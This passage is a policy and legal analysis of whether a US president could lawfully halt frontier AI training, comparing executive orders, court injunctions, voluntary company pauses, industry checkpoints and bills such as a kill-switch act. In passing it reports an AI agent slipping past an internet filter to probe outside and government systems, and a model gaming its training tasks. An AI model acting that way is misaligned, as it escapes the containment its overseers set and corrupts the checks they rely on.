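Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written soon after the executive order, argues that the administration prefers to govern by controlling access to something companies need, which lets it reward allies and punish enemies. The order never defines a "trusted partner", and within a day of its signing one law firm was urging companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to be chosen. Axios' *AI+ Government* found that without clear rules, companies have to deal with personalities and politics as well as policy.

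The secret framework may have added to this advantage. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption for cheaper open models may make this exclusion matter less.

Worse abuses remain hypothetical. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

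A general halt would leave less room for favouritism than a letter to one company, because every developer above the same threshold would stop on the same day. But officials would soon have to decide who could resume and which military or safety projects could continue in the meantime, and a company on good terms with the White House might get its exemption first. Published criteria would reduce this risk, but they would not help much if only one laboratory had the dangerous model. Singling out that company would then be right, but it would look like a vendetta if the evidence stayed secret.

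### Losing the statute

A government that loses in court can lose powers it would need more later. The CDC's eviction ban of August 2021 protected tenants for 23 days before the Supreme Court ended it. The Court cited that ruling in January 2022, when it blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, and again that June, when it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power over power plants. Between those two decisions, a federal judge in Florida relied on the same ruling to strike down the CDC's mask requirement for planes and trains, which rested on the same 1944 law as the eviction ban. These losses left the CDC with less power under that law for the next epidemic.

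The August order was only part of the cause, because a majority of the Court already doubted the CDC's authority in June. But the June dispute had ended without a full Supreme Court opinion against the agency, and the August order led to one.

A halt order under the Defense Production Act could lead to a court ruling that limits later presidents. Suppose the Supreme Court held that the power to "allocate" facilities never lets the government leave them idle. A later president might then be unable to use the Act to shut down data centres during an attack by an AI system, even if judges might have accepted a broader reading of "allocate" had the question first come up in that emergency.

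Supporters can reply that a court cannot remove a power Congress never granted. A clear defeat might even be useful, because it would show Congress, while there was still time to legislate, that the government had no emergency power to halt AI development. That is a fair answer if Congress responds. Otherwise, the government will have lost a useful uncertainty about its authority and received a clear ruling that it lacks the power.

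The government could limit the damage by not appealing an early loss, since a district judge's opinion does not bind other judges. But a halt needs appeals and stays to last beyond its first few weeks, and appeals produce binding precedent. The longer a president fights to keep a doubtful order in force, the greater the risk of a ruling that limits the government's authority in later cases.

### What developers, customers and the public would learn

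People may take the next warning less seriously if the last one looked foolish. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report on Fable, joked about printing the prompt "fix this code" on T-shirts and labelling them as munitions. A future official with evidence of a real loss of control would have to persuade some of the same security experts.

The government need not lose all trust. Thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought the White House needs the ability to take a model offline and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. Officials could protect their credibility by letting several outside experts examine the evidence, even if only in private. A government that ignored good warnings for fear of embarrassment would lose far more trust if a disaster followed.

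Developers might respond by telling the government less. In June, a report from Amazon led to the shutdown of a product made by Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested. According to thezvi, Anthropic had told officials about its release plans in advance and heard no objection until the Friday of the order. If evidence of danger can stop a company's work, its managers have a reason to run fewer tests or record the results vaguely.

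So far there is little sign of this. OpenAI disclosed the escape of its AI agents five weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress mentions many other disclosures of AI models hacking outside systems. Anthropic also agreed in its settlement to give officials more information. But companies may have less choice about reporting that their models have broken into somebody else's computers. A worrying result from an internal test is easier to keep quiet, and officials can only demand information they know exists.

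Some customers looked abroad. The security executive Alex Stamos, who wrote an open letter against the June order, said the industry was "awash with backup contracts" with non-American companies, according to thezvi. Stratfor, a risk-analysis firm, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the new limits on releases and exports could help Chinese rivals sell their models overseas. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written from India, examined what the American rules would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on another government.

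A backup contract is a precaution, though, and none of these sources measures how much business has moved. A halt to training would leave current products on sale, so customers would have less reason to leave than they did in June. The commercial damage would be greater if customers concluded that any American model might disappear without notice.

### Officials and their lawyers

The officials who carried out a president's halt order would all have sworn to support the Constitution. Commerce officials would write the letters, inspectors would visit the data centres and Justice Department lawyers would defend the order in court.

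Government employees can act on a plausible reading of a statute without breaking their oath. A government could hardly function if its employees refused every order that a court might strike down. Their actions would be harder to defend if they knew that their superiors expected to lose in court and wanted only the weeks before a ruling.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments are not frivolous and that it has no improper purpose, such as causing "unnecessary delay". A government lawyer may therefore argue for a doubtful reading of the Defense Production Act, but should not ask for an extra week just to keep the chips idle. The government might answer that delay is the purpose of the order and so cannot be unnecessary, but few lawyers would want to make that argument to a judge.

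Before any lawsuit, the president would normally ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the order was lawful. The office's guidelines require it to give its best view of the law, not just a defensible one. If it thought the order would probably fail, the president could go ahead only by overruling it, finding a lawyer who would approve the order, or not asking the office.

Lower officials cannot be relied on to refuse illegitimate orders. In *The obedience dilemma*, Žgur (2026) studied officials in Slovenia, where the government removed more than 25,000 people from the register of permanent residents in 1992. Žgur observes that legal systems require officials to disobey illegitimate orders, but that in practice officials often obey them. This helps a president who wants a halt to take effect within hours, but the same officials would probably also carry out a much worse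 order.

The political scientists Dragu and Polborn call written legal protections "parchment barriers" because a government can ignore them. In their view, limited government depends on how consistently officials observe the law. One halt order probably wouldn't change the habits of a whole civil service, but after a series of them, officials might come to treat a legal limit as an estimate of how long they have before a judge stops them.

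### Would the president obey the ruling?

The argument for the order would still apply after a court ruled against it. A president who believed that a training run could kill millions of people would have little reason to believe otherwise three weeks later, when a judge decided what Congress had meant by "allocate". The president might then defy the court, as Lincoln did. In May 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, and Lincoln kept the suspension in force.

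Issuing a doubtful order is still different from defying a judgment. Until a court rules, officials can sincerely claim that the law may be on their side. After a court rules against them, anything they do to enforce the order is knowingly unlawful. Presidents have generally respected this difference. Truman gave the steel mills back after the Supreme Court ruled against him, and the government complied with Lin's injunction for five months. The Interior Department came closer to defiance in 2010, when it issued a new drilling ban after a judge suspended the first, but it did not claim a right to ignore the judge.

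A president could promise in advance to obey the courts, which would make defiance more embarrassing. But nobody can be sure the president would keep that promise, and the temptation to break it would grow with the claimed danger.

### Does a catastrophe outweigh all this?

Supporters of a halt can accept all these harms and still argue that a catastrophe would be far worse, since courts and statutes are of no use to people who are dead. Lincoln made the same kind of argument when he asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to keep that one from being violated.

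Opponents reply that false alarms are much more common than true ones. The public evidence suggests that the June scare was a false alarm. False alarms are hard to count because a halt that prevented a disaster might look the same as a halt that nobody needed. But if true emergencies are rare, even officials with good judgment could make many mistakes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 AI scares and 10 are genuine. A government that acts on weak evidence orders a halt in 9 of the genuine cases and in 45 of the other 990. It judges more than 95 per cent of the harmless scares correctly, yet five out of every six orders are mistakes. If 20 per cent of the halts ordered in genuine cases prevent a catastrophe, each order has a one in 30 chance of preventing one (one-sixth of 20 per cent).

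An order is then worth issuing if the catastrophe would be more than 30 times as bad as the damage from one order. People who think AI could kill a large part of humanity would say the catastrophe easily exceeds that threshold. False alarms alone therefore do not defeat the argument from catastrophe.

False alarms matter more if each one makes the next halt less likely to work. A stricter government that waits for strong evidence orders a halt in only 6 of the 10 genuine cases, but also in only 6 of the harmless ones. It therefore issues one mistaken order for each correct one, while the less strict government issues five. The table shows each government's chance of preventing the catastrophe in a genuine emergency, assuming that its usual number of false alarms comes first.

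| Effectiveness lost after each false alarm | Acts on weak evidence | Waits for strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 12% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 30% | 3% | 8% |

If false alarms do no lasting harm, the government should act on weak evidence and accept the mistakes. If each one makes later orders 30 per cent less effective, a government that waits for stronger evidence does almost three times as well, even though it misses four genuine emergencies in ten. Nobody knows the real figure, which would depend on how far courts narrowed the statute, how soon companies sued next time and how many people still believed the warnings. Even someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe therefore has reason to care about this harm.

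The argument from catastrophe also leaves out the danger of giving a president this much power. According to the Center for American Progress, frontier models may soon be the world's most valuable economic, security and information tools. A president who could stop any laboratory, decide who used its models and act each time before the courts could intervene would have extraordinary power, and a bad president could do irreversible harm with it. Both this harm and the disaster that the halt is meant to prevent are only possibilities.

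Officials who waited for strong evidence might need weeks to gather it, and in the fastest scenarios they would have only days. To be ready sooner, they would need to know what was happening inside the laboratories before a crisis began, which would require either the companies' cooperation or a law that compelled it.

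## Could the same time be bought lawfully?

A government can lawfully get a pause of one or two weeks from a company that agrees to stop. It might get a slightly longer pause from an unwilling company by going to court first, if a judge accepted a weak claim. Stopping every developer for months would take an act of Congress. The table compares these routes with a halt order designed to do less legal damage.

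| Route | How soon work could stop | Likely duration | Who would stop | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses by itself | Hours | 11 days to two weeks in 2026 | One company | Secure |
| A company delays at officials' request | Hours or days | About two weeks for GPT-5.6 | Companies that agree | Secure unless officials coerce them |
| Laboratories agree on checkpoints | Months | As long as they keep the agreement | Companies that sign | Secure if it satisfies antitrust law |
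| The government asks a court for a TRO | One to three days | Two to four weeks | Companies the government sues | Lawful to ask, but no clear claim |
| Congress passes an emergency law | Days at best, usually months | Whatever Congress chooses | Every developer, if Congress wishes | Strong |
| Officials use a power enacted in advance | Hours | Weeks to years | Whoever the law covers | Strong |
| The president issues a self-limiting halt order | Hours | Up to three weeks | Named companies | Doubtful |

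### Companies that stop by themselves

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the filter that kept it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company promised not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for other weaknesses. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

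This pause covered more than many halt orders would, because it stopped some of the company's internal use of its best models as well as their training. It also had a clear purpose and a clear end.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first, in August, lasted two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that OpenAI had judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its own safety policy required a pause at that level. But Perez writes that the company paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It moved the model to isolated test systems and continued developing it.

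A company can also change its policy. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Rivals may not follow, either. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Perez notes that Anthropic had already rolled back some training in February, after finding that a model was gaming its tasks, and frozen some training environments in April. It disclosed neither interruption until August, so other laboratories had no chance to match them.

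### Agreeing on a pace

In September, Amodei proposed a more coordinated approach. He suggested placing independent evaluators inside each company, with the same access as employees and a right to publish their findings. He also suggested checkpoints, where laboratories would agree not to pass a defined level of capability until they had met stated conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day, and OpenAI committed to the evaluators.

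Checkpoints could gain more time than a halt order, and at the right moment, because they would take effect when a model became dangerous rather than when a president acted. But they would depend on contracts and goodwill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in telling Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

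On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord recommending four layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

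Rivals that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored, and this section does not expire with the allocation power. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies during the pandemic, but that agreement took effect only in August 2020, five months into the emergency. Officials who wanted to use it for AI would need to start before a crisis.

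### When a request stops being voluntary

OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June is the clearest case of a pause at the government's request. The general release came about two weeks after the limited one. According to Perez, the voluntary testing agreements behind the request date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed them. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined similar arrangements by May 2026. The request delayed customers' access but did not stop OpenAI from using the model for research.

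Courts have considered official pressure of this kind mainly in cases about speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it by hinting at enforcement against them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such pressure, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Judges in such cases consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

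By those measures, the phone call to Anthropic on 12 June, with its 90-minute deadline, was close to an order. The request to OpenAI looks milder, but it came two weeks after its rival had lost its best model, so nobody needed to state the threat. A developer would still have trouble using *Vullo*, because releasing a model may not count as speech.

A pause is voluntary if the company would lose only the government's goodwill or help with security by refusing. But if officials would respond to a refusal with an export letter that the law may not support, the pause depends on the same doubtful authority as a halt order.

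A settled procedure would make this easier to judge. Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the voluntary review in the draft executive order of May 2026 because the alternative was access through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. The draft allowed 90 days for review before release, and the final order allowed 30. Neither version covered training.

### Going to court first

A president could ask a judge to halt the work rather than order the halt directly. The Justice Department would sue the leading developers, give the judge any secret evidence in private and request a temporary restraining order the same day. If the judge granted the order and later renewed it, the government would gain up to four weeks before it had to justify a preliminary injunction.

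To get a TRO, the government would need a claim, a legal right that the court could enforce. No federal law clearly gives it one against a dangerous training run, though Congress has provided such claims for other dangers. Under workplace safety law, which Perez cites, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site but can recommend that the labour secretary go to court. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator sue to stop dangerous pollution immediately. If a lawsuit would take too long, the regulator can issue its own order lasting up to 60 days.

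Existing laws sometimes cover a new technology well enough. In 2011 the Justice Department used fraud and wiretapping laws to obtain a temporary restraining order against the criminals behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The order let officials send the infected computers a command to stop running the malware.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the federal computer-crime law, which lets victims of hacking, including government bodies, seek an injunction. The government might use it if a developer's AI agents broke into federal systems. But the law mainly covers intentional break-ins, and the developer would say it never intended one. A judge would also be more likely to forbid further hacking than to stop all training.

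Government lawyers might also cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a rail strike although no statute clearly authorised the lawsuit. But the strike was blocking trains and the mail, which a training run does not do, and modern courts are wary of creating remedies that Congress has not provided.

Even a weak legal claim can gain time. In June 1971, the Nixon administration sued to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge granted a temporary restraining order on 15 June and refused an injunction four days later, but higher courts kept the restraint in place until the Supreme Court ruled against the government on 30 June. The restraint lasted 15 days, including 11 after the first ruling against the government. In the *Progressive* case, where the government could rely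 on a statute, the restraint lasted six months.

Going to court first is easier to defend than issuing a doubtful order, because a judge decides before anyone has to stop development. But the judge may refuse on the first day, and the government would gain nothing. A president who then ordered a halt on the same legal theory would have trouble claiming to believe the order was lawful.

### Asking Congress

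Congress can act within days when it has a deadline and a draft ready. On 28 November 2022, President Biden asked Congress to impose a labour agreement to prevent a national rail strike, and he signed the law on 2 December. A short act authorising a 60-day AI halt could in principle pass as quickly. The act would resolve the main objections to a halt order, though developers could still argue that training is speech.

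AI bills have moved much more slowly. House committees approved 11 over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

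- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. It would give the commerce secretary power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it became law. Most of its other measures would start 18 months later, including limits on how fast a model's capabilities may grow.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
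- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. The original version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), concentrated on audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

SAFE comes closest to what supporters of a halt want. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and its limits on growth could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the next Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) dates even the outline of the SAFE draft to 19 November. Congress could avoid the 18-month wait by passing the emergency power separately.

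A narrower bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Homeland security officials could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The idea has some Republican support. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

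The Kill Switch Act would be of little use against a general acceleration of AI research. Perez notes that officials could act only after an incident. The bill also sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for ending it.

### What a power enacted in advance can do

Aviation law shows how much time a clear legal power can provide. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model immediately, though it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before investigators had established the cause, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. It set no date for their return, and airlines could fly them again once they had made the required changes to software and training.

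Perez looked for similar powers in 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. The only American one is a California law that requires developers to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labelling of AI-generated content.

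None of the 40 specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but gives no public authority the power to do so. In South Korea, by contrast, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown, so nobody is clearly in charge.

If a president ordered a halt without a legal procedure in place, officials would have to invent one during the emergency, including the test a developer must pass before it can resume. A new law would need to supply that procedure and also require the technical means to stop a system. Perez examined about 1,200 reported AI incidents and found that nothing had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. In the incidents involving AI agents, the technical ability to stop them was usually missing, rather than the legal authority.

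### A halt order that limits itself

If Congress has not acted and the companies refuse, a president could still issue a doubtful order and include the limits that Perez recommends Congress require of stop orders. The order would give reasons, expire quickly unless officials show a fresh need, and specify both the conditions for resuming work and who certifies that a company has met them.

A short fixed term has the largest effect on the time gained. In the invented example used earlier to estimate the delay, a 21-day limit would reduce the expected time in force from 26.6 days to 14. This figure is based on an 80 per cent chance of the order lasting the first 14 days and a 40 per cent chance of it lasting the next seven.

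But the limit might also make companies and courts more willing to leave the order alone. A company may not bother to sue over three weeks, and in June 2021 Justice Kavanaugh voted to let the eviction ban stand partly because it had only a few weeks left. If those chances rose to 95 and 80 per cent, the expected time in force would be 18.9 days and the net delay about 9 days, compared with 13 in the original example. This would work only once, because a company that expected a renewal would sue as if the order had no limit.

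Published reasons take time to write, and they give developers something to rebut. Anthropic took only three days in March to answer the government's claim that the company might disable its own models. But judges blocked the Gulf drilling moratorium and the first Revolution Wind order largely because officials had explained them badly. Publishing reasons is likely to make an order last longer if the evidence is good and end sooner if it is bad. Clear conditions for resuming work would let some companies restart sooner, but would also encourage them to negotiate instead of suing.

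The order could name only the few companies with the most advanced systems. This would leave out hundreds of smaller firms that might otherwise sue and make the order look less like a takeover of a whole industry. The narrower order would gain almost as much time, as long as the list included every company near the frontier.

The weaker the government's case, the more time it would give up by agreeing to immediate review. The government could promise to file its evidence on the first day and accept a hearing within a week, which might end the halt on day 8 instead of day 26. In return, it could ask the companies to stay stopped until the judge ruled. The Kill Switch Act would favor the government more. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, with review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the request would not suspend the order.

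Compensation could lengthen a halt considerably. If the government had to repay a developer's lost revenue, the developer would have more trouble showing irreparable harm and would be less likely to win an injunction. Compensation would also be fairer. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf lost roughly 60,000 jobs after the drilling moratorium, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. But officials cannot promise money that Congress has not provided, so the president could only offer to ask Congress for it.

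On the day of the order, the president could ask Congress to ratify it and could attach a bill based on the emergency power in SAFE. If Congress agreed, the halt could continue on a secure legal basis for as long as the new law allowed. If Congress voted no, the president would be acting against its expressed will, and a court would probably end the order sooner. If Congress did nothing, that could also count against the order in court, as it did in the eviction case. The president could therefore write the order to expire unless Congress approved it within 21 days.

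A president who promises only to follow court judgments gives up no lawful time. To be worth much, the promise should also rule out issuing an equivalent order after a defeat in court. That broader promise would give up a lot of time. A court blocked the Gulf moratorium after 25 days, but the government kept the rigs idle for another 112 days, mostly by issuing a second order. Companies might obey the first order more readily if they could trust the broader promise. The president could make it more credible by including it in the order and repeating it to the judge at the first hearing.
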